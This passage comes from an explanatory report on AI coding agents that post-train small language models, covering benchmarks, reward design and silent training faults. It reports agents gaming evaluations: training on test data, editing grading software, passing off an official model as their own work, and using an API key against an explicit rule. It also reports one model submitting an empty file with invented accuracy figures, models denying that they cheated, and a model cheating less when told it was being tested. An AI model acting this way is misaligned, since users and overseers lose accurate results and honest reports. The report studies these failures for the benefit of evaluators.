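Tests where the official training raised scores only a little therefore get more weight. A point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

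Agents may run the evaluation script as often as they like, so they can test their models on the final problems before submitting. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and in the run described below the agent checked its model on 150 of them before submitting it. Picking whichever of several versions scores best on these problems inflates the final score a little, as it did in Hu and Tang's experiments. This inflation could account for a gain of two points, but it hardly matters for a gain of thirty.

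### One run, from 0% to 37.3%

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested the untrained model on 20 problems. The model solved none of them. The agent then searched for a programming dataset and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA. The script removed training examples that contained any of more than 70 function names from HumanEval. This was sensible, but such a filter misses a HumanEval problem if its function has a different name in the training data.

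The first training run made two passes over 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours, more than the agent had left. It then hit a time limit and stopped. Anyone checking the progress bar early on could have predicted that the run would not finish in time. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for an H100, the failed run cost $14 to $17.

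With just under four hours left, the agent cut the training to a single pass over 20,000 examples, and this time it finished. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs this file because it also handles images, downloaded it and got a score of 28.7%. A last training run, with two passes over 30,000 examples, raised the score to 37.3%.

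The whole job took 104 turns over 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API fees for Opus 4.5. Renting the GPU would add $23 to $28.

The agent recovered from two failures that would have stopped many beginners. It is harder to tell how much programming the small model learned. Base models often fail these tests because they put the answer in the wrong format, so Gemma may have been able to program despite scoring 0%. SFT teaches the format along with everything else. The official versions of the four models average 71.5% on HumanEval.

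### Scores

These were the main results in March 2026:

| Model or agent | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Official versions of the models | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 21.4% |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 9.9% |
| Base models without examples | 7.5% |

Rank and colleagues got the 18.1% without any training, by putting a few solved examples into the prompt (known as few-shot prompting). The untrained models then did better than the models from 16 of the 22 agent set-ups.

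The best agent's lead over this baseline comes entirely from function calling. Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on BFCL, the function-calling test, against 1.7% for few-shot prompting. At BFCL's weight, that difference adds 5.5 points to the agent's overall score, more than its whole lead of 5.1. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of the agent's work produced slightly lower scores than putting a few examples in the prompt. On HumanEval, for instance, Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% and few-shot prompting 31.5%. The comparison is not exact, because the few-shot tests also used a different prompt format, and a trained model has the advantage of working without the examples. Still, a non-expert should try a better prompt before paying for training.

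Results also vary widely between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so the same request can produce an excellent model in one run and a useless one in the next. A user who runs the job once will not know which they got unless the model is obviously broken.

Scores also depend on the tool the agent runs in. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex. In OpenCode, an open-source alternative, it scored only 7.7%, barely above the score without any training. Many agents stopped long before their ten hours were up, and Sonnet 4.5 typically finished within two or three.

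In three cases an agent beat the official model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's version scores 67%. On the same test, an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. These are real achievements on a single GPU, but the official models also have to chat, write and reason, while the agent's model only has to pass one test. The third win was on GPQA, where the agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. This win is much weaker than Rank and colleagues suggest when they call it substantial. The gap is about nine of the test's 448 questions, which is less than the standard error of one score, and random guessing gets 25%.

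Agents have improved since March. The benchmark's maintainers have released versions 1.1 and 1.2, and scores from the three versions are not comparable. Some of the gains also came from distillation, in which the small model trains on answers written by a stronger one. Distillation is legitimate where the rules allow it, but its results depend on the stronger model as well as the agent's skill. Other developers have built more elaborate software around the agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several such systems and generates practice tasks from which a model can learn to do post-training. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page charts the public leaderboard and records each entry's score and the software around the model.

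*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for newer agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, with the original weights. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex raised the model from 4.5% to 36.5%, and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code reached 30.8%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 30.3% despite scoring zero on function calling. The official version of Qwen3-4B scores 44.8%.

These agents are much closer to the official model than the March agents seemed to be, although Qwen3-4B is also the easiest of the four models to improve by prompting. Rank and colleagues' few-shot scores for this model come to 28.6% under the same weights. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost eight points higher, and seven of those points came from function calling. On this evidence, even the newer agents mostly taught the model to produce the right kind of output. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came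 out in November 2026, are stronger models and may well do better.

### Why the agents seldom chose RL

The agents were free to choose a training method, and all of them relied mainly on SFT. Rank and colleagues read the training scripts and found RL only in those of the Claude agents. Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, in each case after a round of SFT. The rewards were simple checks of the final answer. For creative writing, Sonnet 4.6 also made one attempt at DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

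The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings for SFT. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for a task, and sometimes more.

There is little sign that RL helped. Sonnet 4.6 had the best HumanEval score of any agent, 42.4%, but scored only 25.7% on GSM8K, where GPT-5.2 reached 55.9% without RL. This comparison is weak evidence, because Sonnet 4.6 had only one run per task and differs from GPT-5.2 in many other ways. Still, SFT was a reasonable choice here, since RL is slow and needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

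A non-expert who asks an agent for a better model without naming a method will therefore probably get SFT, which gives the small model no reward to exploit. A badly specified reward becomes a risk if the user asks for RL by name, or if the agent has no good answers for the model to imitate and needs a reward instead. PostTrainBench provides little evidence about these cases because the few rewards used in it were based on an answer key. Agent^2 RL-Bench, a separate benchmark, tests agents on RL itself.

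Reward hacking can still happen when the coding agent chooses SFT, because the agent is trying to raise its own score. It can do this by training a better model or by training the model on the test data.

### How the agents cheated

In early trials with simpler instructions, a Codex agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded a model that already followed instructions instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then spelled out the rules and added the judge.

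That did not stop the cheating. In a later round, the judge raised 23 flags against five agents for contamination, meaning test questions were in the training data. Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Eight of these came from its 12 runs on HumanEval, so if each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged two thirds of its HumanEval runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro received no flags.

Rank and colleagues found four ways in which test material got into the training data:

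| Method | Example | What a user would need to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the test itself | MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times | The dataset's name in the script |
| Copying questions into "synthetic" data | Opus 4.6 gave HumanEval functions new names and kept the problems and tests | That the invented examples match real test questions |
| Writing data to fit the test | Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's grading criteria and wrote training examples to match | Which files the agent had read |
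| Using a dataset that contains test questions | Opus 4.6 loaded a public collection with problems derived from HumanEval | What is inside somebody else's dataset |

Some of this may have been carelessness. A person could easily download the public collection without knowing where its problems came from. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on BFCL's test questions, apparently because the copy on Hugging Face stores the questions in a section labelled "train". The same agent holds the 89% record on BFCL. A run that the judge flags gets the base model's score, so the record presumably comes from a clean run, unless the judge missed something.

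Renaming the functions is harder to excuse, as is a comment Opus 4.6 wrote in one of its scripts describing the data below it as exact test samples with the correct answers.

Other agents broke different rules. After several failed training runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B as its own work and said so in a note in the script. Gemini 3 Pro had trained SmolLM3 with the wrong prompt format, so it relabelled the model as a different type to make the evaluation script switch formats. It mentioned this in its final message to the user, but a non-expert who didn't know what a prompt format is wouldn't see that anything was wrong.

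In one run, an agent spent someone else's money by using an API key for a forbidden purpose. The evaluation needed a key to OpenAI's API for the judge model, and the script told the agents not to use the key for anything else. Two and a half hours into a run on creative writing, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule and switched to public data. By about the seventh hour, after training a series of models that wrote garbage, it considered generating 200 to 500 training examples through the API, and then did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited text a model can consider at once. If they are right, telling the agent once at the start of a long job is not enough. A separate key with a spending limit would protect the user better.

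Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, because Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no flags. With so few agents, the pattern could be specific to Opus 4.6.

### Why the user would see only a good score

Contamination causes no crash or warning. The training loss falls, the test score rises and the agent reports success, as it would after training on uncontaminated data. The evidence was in the scripts and logs, which a non-expert cannot easily check. Even a user who reads code would have to know that a section labelled "train" holds the test questions.

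The consequences depend on the type of cheating. A model that has memorised 448 science questions will perform worse than expected on new ones. But the official model that Kimi K2.5 substituted would have pleased most users, since it is better than anything the agent had managed to train. Users would be wrong only about where the model came from, and would probably trust the next training run too much.

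*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an even cruder case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by RL without SFT, had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure. The submission passed the automatic check, and a user who read only the report would have seen plausible numbers.

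A user can ask a second agent to review the first one's work. The instructions for PostTrainBench's judge are public, and under them any unclear overlap with the test counts as a violation, which is a good default. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a judge model was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that hidden tests added little. Less clear cases are harder. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both judge models and human inspection can be unreliable, and plants known loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect their use.

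Complaints from ordinary users give some idea of what people do notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, sorted by a language model and not verified. About 6% involve reward hacking and 2.4% faked metrics, while 43% involve agents that did more than the user wanted. These are shares of complaints, not rates of cheating, and they leave out every case where the user was satisfied with a false result.

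### Closing the loopholes

Much of the cheating was possible because the agent had access to things it did not need. Thaman tested how much restricting this access helps, using 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. In the ordinary version, the grading scripts and other revealing files were in the same workspace as the task, as is common. In the hardened version, the agent could see fewer files and could not change the grading files, and the grader checked each step more strictly.

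Cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents were mostly able to do the work honestly. For example, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, came across a file with the answers and copied them. When it had no access to the file, it solved the task properly.

Protecting the grading process alone reduced cheating by 41.5%, and limiting file access alone reduced it by 36.9%, both well short of the measures' combined effect. All 13 models cheated more often on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, though these two increases are too small to mean much on their own. The overall increase fits the Kimi and Codex cases in PostTrainBench, where the agents broke the rules after hours of failed training.

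Thaman's results also give some evidence that RL may make models cheat more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model, V3 mostly with SFT and R1-Zero only with RL. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and R1-Zero cheated more in all four kinds of task. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL.

Hardening a benchmark also tends to leave some loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models were told to look for ways to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They found ways to cheat on 22% of the tasks, and closing one loophole often left others open. Specialists built those benchmarks, and a non-expert's home-made test is unlikely to be harder to cheat on.

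A user running a training job can easily copy some of these measures, such as keeping the test questions on another machine and running the final evaluation there. That doesn't help with a well-known public test like HumanEval, because an agent with internet access can download the questions. A private set of examples from the user's own work is safer and usually closer to what the user wants.

### Do newer models cheat less?

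The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tests cover 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, and count some harmful shortcuts as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

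Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% for cheating, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The same article lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and several open-weight models among the worst. A non-expert who picks a cheap or free model as the coding agent may therefore get one that cheats far more than the leading models.

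The scores may be low partly because models recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this, tested only one task, and calls the result very tentative. But if the effect is general, benchmarks that the model recognises as such will understate how often it cheats when working for an ordinary user.

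*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in the second half of 2026 and caught all five cheating. Most would not admit it when asked, so a user who asks an agent whether it cheated may get a false answer.

Explicit instructions not to cheat reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without a ban on cheating. The strictest wording, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after a warning than without one.

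The wording of an ordinary request can also lead agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six leading models that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. Even when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These experiments involved teams, but a single agent that works from the notes of earlier sessions, as in NVIDIA's version of autoresearch, also reads about past shortcuts. Deleting a contaminated model may not be enough if the notes still describe how it got its score.

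## Whether agents can build the reinforcement learning part: Agent^2 RL-Bench

PostTrainBench's scores provide little evidence about whether agents can build an RL experiment, because nearly every agent chose SFT. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, tested this directly. One agent built a working RL run that took a model from almost complete failure to 93%. On the other tasks, agents got their best results from supervised training.

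### Six tasks on three levels

Each agent starts in an isolated workspace with a base model, data, instructions and access to a grading service. It trains a model, submits it for a score and tries again until its budget runs out. The benchmark's software records every submission and every change to the code.

The six tasks fall into three levels. On the first, a fixed rule scores the answers, and on the second, a judge does. On the third, the model must act in an environment step by step, and the agent's code must collect the model's attempts while training continues. This level is the hardest to program because the code must connect the model to the environment, track many unfinished attempts and link each final score to every action that led to it.

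Chen and colleagues tested five agent systems with six driver models. The driver is the language model that makes the decisions, and the agent system is the software around it.

### From 6% to 93% on household chores

The success came on ALFWorld, a text game on the third level. According to *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026), the model must interpret a household goal, type valid actions and bring the game to the required end state. In the April version of *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (2026), one agent raised a model's success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%, using SFT first and then GRPO on live attempts. The May revision gives the starting rate as 4.85%. ALFWorld has 134 unseen validation games, according to *AgentWorld* (2026), and the April rates exactly match 8 and 125 wins out of 134, so the two starting rates differ by one or two games.

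The agent's final score of 93% is close to what researchers get with their own methods. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 90.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with about 73% and 78% for plain GRPO. The comparison with the agent is rough because the starting models and the preparation may differ, but the agent clearly wrote a working training loop.

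Starting with SFT was important. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model wins 5.97% of its games, all games are equally hard and each group contains eight attempts, the chance that a whole group fails is

$$(1 - 0.0597)^8 \approx 0.61$$

About three in five groups would have equal scores, so the model would learn nothing from them. The real share would be higher, because the wins would cluster in the easier games. If SFT first raised the success rate to 50%, fewer than one group in a hundred would have equal scores. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* also uses SFT before RL on ALFWorld, so the agent was following an established method. That is good enough for most users, who only need a method that works.

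In ALFWorld, the agent also doesn't have to make the hardest decision, which is what to reward, because the game determines whether the chore is done. The result is strong evidence that an agent can build the RL machinery, but not that it can choose a good reward.

### Why supervised training usually won

On DeepSearchQA, a test whose questions require extended searching, the best gain was 2.75 points, which was within the evaluation's noise. ALFWorld was the only task on which live RL produced the best final model.

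On the interactive tasks, changing the driver while keeping the same agent system raised the improvement from almost nothing to 78 points. The revised paper also reports large differences between single runs, so some of that gap may be luck. It concludes that stable RL by agents "remains rare under fixed budgets".

Human teams with small budgets often make the same choice as the agents. *SERA* (2026) explains that RL needs live attempts during training, sandboxes to run them in and software to coordinate the attempts with the model updates. It adds that results are sensitive to the settings, the reward and the random seed. Its team of one researcher, two engineers and two advisers considered RL difficult and trained its coding model on synthetic data instead. Agent^2 RL-Bench dates from April, so newer drivers may do better.

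### Faults in the agents' training work

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model is "not just a coding problem", because the agent must also plan, prepare data, evaluate its models and keep track of its experiments for many hours. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* counts what went wrong in a random sample of 100 attempts by leading models at its practice tasks, and in another 100 after the agents were given extra guidance.

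| Fault | Per 100 attempts | With extra guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong end-of-text handling | 23 | 14 |
| Too little training data | 22 | 3 |
| More than 90% synthetic data | 22 | 18 |
| No final model | 4 | 0 |

Most of this work was supervised training, so the counts apply only indirectly to RL. But RL often starts from a model trained this way and inherits its faults.

The most common fault is in how the model stops generating text. A base model continues text indefinitely, so training has to teach it to end each answer with a marker, and the software has to be set to stop at that marker. If either part is missing, the model may answer correctly and then keep generating text until it reaches the length limit. In a later RL run, a reward function that takes the last number in the text as the answer could then mark a correct answer wrong.

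Some agents also tried one recipe after another without looking at the questions their model got wrong, a fault the table doesn't count. The extra guidance told them to examine these failures, choose data accordingly, check the special markers and submit the model in the right format. With this guidance, they averaged 9.3 training iterations per attempt, down from 11.9, while the number that helped rose slightly, from 3.05 to 3.32. A non-expert could copy these instructions for free.

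On PostTrainBench, the share of iterations that improved the score differed widely between models:

| Model | Helpful iterations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 112 of 586 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 108 of 522 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57 of 140 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98 of 202 | 49% |

GPT-5.4 ran many small experiments, often on a few hundred examples, and averaged 21 iterations and four improvements per task. Some of these improvements may be luck. If an improvement means a new best score, 21 useless changes would produce two or three by chance, by the same calculation as for autoresearch. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest share and the best final score of the four, but it trained its models on a stronger model's answers in 10 of the 28 tasks.

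All four models completed at least one training run on every task. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so on only 10 of 28 tasks, because its scripts often failed before training began. After SFT on successful attempts from RSI-Dojo, it completed a run on 24 tasks, but the final model it produced beat the starting model on only 15.

In *ai trains ai trainer*, the individual developer Danau5tin describes trying to teach the same skill with RL, using the training service Tinker to train a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model then writes and runs training jobs itself. Its scores on tasks held out of training rose and then levelled off or dipped, though the developer calls the individual averages noisy because each comparison used only ten attempts. The project shows that one person can set up even a nested experiment like this, but not that a beginner could, because someone had to design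 the environment in which the agent practises.

### Which faults crash and which stay silent

A crash wastes money, but the user can see that something is wrong. In some software versions, the same mistake can go unnoticed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from Hugging Face's training software. When a model trains on conversations, the software uses markers in the conversation template to separate the words the model should learn to produce from those that came from the user or a tool. If the markers are missing, some versions stop with an error. Others count no words towards the loss and keep running, so the model learns nothing, although the loss curve can look plausible. A one-line check that at least some words count towards the loss makes the run crash instead.

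Silent faults are common enough in training software that researchers build tests around them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, in which an agent must repair code that never raises an error. In one task, a pass through the data finishes without processing a batch. In another, the optimizer, the part that adjusts the model's parameters, reuses out-of-date information. To pass, an agent must submit a working repair, not just a plausible explanation.

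*BuggyMLE* (2026) shows how an agent can mistake a silent bug for a problem with the settings. In a text-classification task, the bug was in the code that prepared the final submission. Qwen3.5-9B noticed a gap of 0.005 in the validation score and spent 43 turns adjusting settings without opening the faulty file. A version of the model trained with RL on such bugs inspected that code and fixed it within 12 turns. Leading agents would probably do better than Qwen3.5-9B, which is a small model, but its work would have looked reasonable to a user watching it.

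In RL, faults can also occur in the environment that produces the score. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists several from training models to repair software, including two that can occur without stopping a run. If a program fails to build because of a set-up problem, the model can get a reward of zero for an attempt that may have been good. In 2.5% of cases, the grader applied the reference solution itself, so the reward did not depend on what the model had done.

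| Fault | What the user sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible number formats | An error message | The error itself |
| No final model | A missing or unusable file | Loading the model |
| No words count towards the loss | A normal-looking run | Counting those words before training |
| Wrong end-of-text setting | Often just a lower score | Reading a few complete answers |
| Skipped data | A run that finishes normally | Counting the examples processed |
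| Grader rejects correct answers | A low or slowly rising reward | Grading answers whose score is known |
| Set-up failure scored as zero | A low reward | Logging set-up failures separately |

Most of these checks are easy for an agent to run, but the user has to know to ask for them. Some faults also can't be diagnosed just by reading the code. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) cites earlier work in which small coding details in PPO affected results more than the choice of algorithm did. It argues that diagnosing many RL faults requires reasoning about how the trained model behaves.

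### Agents that watch a live run

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether newer agents find silent faults. In their system, *AutoRL*, several agents supervise an RL run in progress. Four watch the training, three propose changes and one decides what to do. Researchers supplied the data, the tests and a starting recipe, so the agents had an easier job than in Agent^2 RL-Bench.

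The agents coped well with visible failures. A run on 224 GPUs lasted 14.7 days and failed 11 times. Seven failures were numerical breakdowns, three involved workers or communication, and one was a clash of number formats caused by an agent's earlier repair. Each time, training resumed from a saved copy of the model. Success on software tasks rose from 52.3% to 63.2% by the last test.

In a second experiment, on silent faults, Tang and colleagues deliberately began with a simple grader for mathematics answers and, as is Hugging Face's default, no penalty for drifting from the original model. Without intervention, the run looked normal at first, but accuracy then fell from 65.5% to 56.1%. When agents managed the run, accuracy rose to 73.2%. Four of their six main changes repaired the grader, which had been misreading multiple-choice options, answers in several parts, mathematical notation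 and units. The other two added and then strengthened the drift penalty. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two kinds of repair, but it shows that agents can find a bad grader by reading the model's answers.

In a third run, on Qwen3-4B, the agents made 131 proposals, 110 of them about grading or data. They adopted 20 changes. Three proposals would have replaced the learning rule, but none of those was adopted. This hardly matters for a non-expert, who benefits more from a correct grader than from a new algorithm.

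A single Codex agent, which is closer to what an ordinary user would have, did much worse than AutoRL with the same driver model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It made only 21 proposals and concentrated on optimization and system settings. The best accuracy during its run was 32.1%, compared with 31.3% for the unmodified recipe and 41.6% for AutoRL.

The model that Codex supervised also lost abilities that the mathematics scores did not measure:

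| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 55.9% | 62.6% |
| Untouched recipe | 46.7% | 57.9% | 63.6% |
| Supervised by Codex | 50.0% | 37.7% | 31.8% |
| Supervised by AutoRL | 66.7% | 59.7% | 65.3% |

A user who checked only AIME would have preferred Codex's model to the untouched one, although its lead was only one problem in 30. Each kind of run was done only once, so Codex may have been unlucky. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the model Codex supervised again lost general knowledge, falling from 38.9% to 25.6% on MMLU-Pro, while the untouched recipe cut the MBPP score from 33.2% to 11.0%. Either way, the user needs to test some abilities the training was not meant to change.

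The driver mattered here too. With GLM-5.2 in place of GPT-6.1 Sol, AutoRL's best accuracy on Qwen3-4B fell to 32.9%. GLM focused on optimization and extra reward terms and did not check whether the answers were graded correctly.

### Who checks a reward that a language model wrote

In AutoRL, the agents repaired a grader for questions with known answers. If there is no answer key, a language model can write the whole reward function, but somebody must decide whether it measures the right thing. Most research on reward functions written this way concerns simulated robots and other control tasks, not training language models.

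NVIDIA's Eureka (2023) is the best-known early system. As Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe it, a language model such as GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one, meaning a program that chooses the robot's actions, and the language model then revises the most promising reward. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls write the search as

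$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} F\big(L(r)\big)$$

where r is a candidate reward, L(r) is the policy trained with it, and F is a separate measure of how well that policy does the job. In Eureka, people supplied F. The language model looked for a reward that would produce good behaviour, but people had already defined good behaviour.

Cardenoso and Caarls's own system, LEARN-Opt, also has a language model write F. The model uses a plain-English description to write three programs that rank the candidates, and the majority decides. This setup is much closer to the position of a non-expert who describes a goal and leaves the rest to an agent.

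Cardenoso and Caarls checked the results with their own measurements, such as the forward speed of a running robot. Over ten runs, LEARN-Opt's rewards did worse on average than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. For a four-legged robot, the default produced a speed of 7.04, while LEARN-Opt's rewards averaged 5.30 and the best of the ten reached 8.07. They therefore recommend several runs. But they used their own measurements to identify the best of the ten, and a user without them could not be sure of picking the same one. When LEARN-Opt could use these measurements during its search, the average speed rose to 7.01 and the results varied much less.

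*A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) automates even more. Its agents turn a plain-English description into a formal problem, a reward, a simulated environment and a trained policy. In the version with error correction, the agents rate their own confidence and may ask a human about anything unclear. The researchers made 20 attempts at each task and recorded whether the formal problem was correct, whether the code ran and whether the policy did the task as described.

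Code often ran without solving the task. In a drone delivery task, 95% of the programs ran but only 45% of the attempts produced a good policy. In a task about managing a shop's stock, 55% ran and 30% produced a good policy. Without A-LAMP's division of labour, GPT-4o succeeded in 10% of attempts at the drone task and 5% at the stock task. Some of its programs ran without errors but had little to do with the task.

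Je-Gal and colleagues could judge the policies because they understood the problems. In a task about scheduling users on a wireless network, they knew it was always best to serve the user with the fastest connection, so they compared the trained policy with that rule. Someone who turns to RL because they don't know the best strategy can't make this comparison.

Reading the agent's explanation is not a reliable check either. In one of A-LAMP's successful cases, a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses a point for every step before it reaches the top. The agent wrote that the objective was to "minimize the cumulative reward", which a car would do by never reaching the top. The policy still worked because the reward formula was correct and the training maximised it. Another run could have a correct explanation and a wrong formula.

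These systems used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano. Current agents write better code, but they still need a measure of success that is separate from the reward. In NVIDIA's star-counting example, only the separate accuracy figure showed how much Codex's partial-credit reward overstated the model's performance. A designer's failed attempt to teach a model to paint illustrates that people who write their own rewards need such a measure just as much.

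## A designer's reward function that failed: teaching a model to paint

Surya Narreddi, a designer and creative technologist in Brooklyn, wanted an AI model to make pictures that people could edit without writing another prompt. Narreddi and two collaborators, Cameron Franz and Alex Wang, used GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to paint flowers by writing code, which people can edit and rerun. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a reward function that failed and the one that replaced it.

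It is unclear how expert the team was. Narreddi's credits on the project include development and RL research as well as design, but the account of the two rewards doesn't cover the team's earlier RL experience, who or what wrote the code, or the cost. Narreddi has called the work "vibe RL training". Raja, in *My first Vibe RL experience*, uses "vibe RL" for post-training in which an agent generates the data, watches the experiments and makes decisions with little prompting. Raja used Codex this way to train a small model to draw diagrams out of text characters. If Narreddi meant the same thing, a coding agent did much of the work, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that.

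### How the model paints

The model receives a request such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour" and writes a JavaScript program that uses p5.brush, a library that imitates paint. For example, the program specifies a petal's outline, and the library makes the pigment bleed past it. A browser in a sandbox runs the program and saves the picture. The reward function scores the picture, and GRPO uses the score to update the model. The model never receives its pictures as input, so the score is its only feedback.

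No mechanical check can decide whether a watercolour is good. The first reward function therefore combined simple checks of the code with the opinions of several judge models:

| Signal | Weight | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the code, with a target of about 3,000 tokens | 32% | Stopped changing by step 30 |
| Five judge scores: aesthetics (15%), recognisability (10%), technique (8%), match with the prompt (8%), depth (7%) | 48% | Correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.95 |
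| HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer | 10% | Still varied between paintings |
| The code compiles | 5% | Probably the same for most paintings |
| The code uses p5.brush | 5% | Probably the same for most paintings |

The reward rose to about 0.65 and stayed there. Every attempt produced the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals.

### Why most of the reward taught nothing

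GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same prompt. Suppose each painting's reward is a constant c, which is equal for the whole group, plus a part q that varies. The constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean:

$$r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r) = (c + q_i) - (c + \operatorname{mean}(q)) = q_i - \operatorname{mean}(q)$$

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the standard deviation either, so the advantages stay exactly the same.

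Suppose four paintings score 0.20, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.26 from the judges and HPSv3. Their advantages are −1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and +1.34. If all four also get full marks for length and the two code checks, each gains 0.42. The rewards become 0.62, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68, with an average of 0.65, but the advantages do not change.

These four scores are invented, but the 0.42 comes from the real weights. If nearly every program passed the code checks and earned full marks for length, about two thirds of the 0.65 on Narreddi's graph had nothing to do with how the paintings looked, and the other signals contributed about 0.23 of a possible 0.58.

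A constant signal therefore doesn't weaken training under the standard formula, but it changes which signals matter. Once length and the code checks had dropped out, the five judges accounted for 48 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or 83%, and HPSv3 for the other 17%. These shares are only a rough guide to each signal's influence, which also depends on how much its scores vary.

The five judges also added little to each other. If n scores vary equally and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average, as a fraction of one score's variance, is

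$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

The fraction would be 0.20 if the five scores were unrelated, but it is 0.92 with a correlation of 0.9, so the five judges provided about as much independent information as 1.1 judges.

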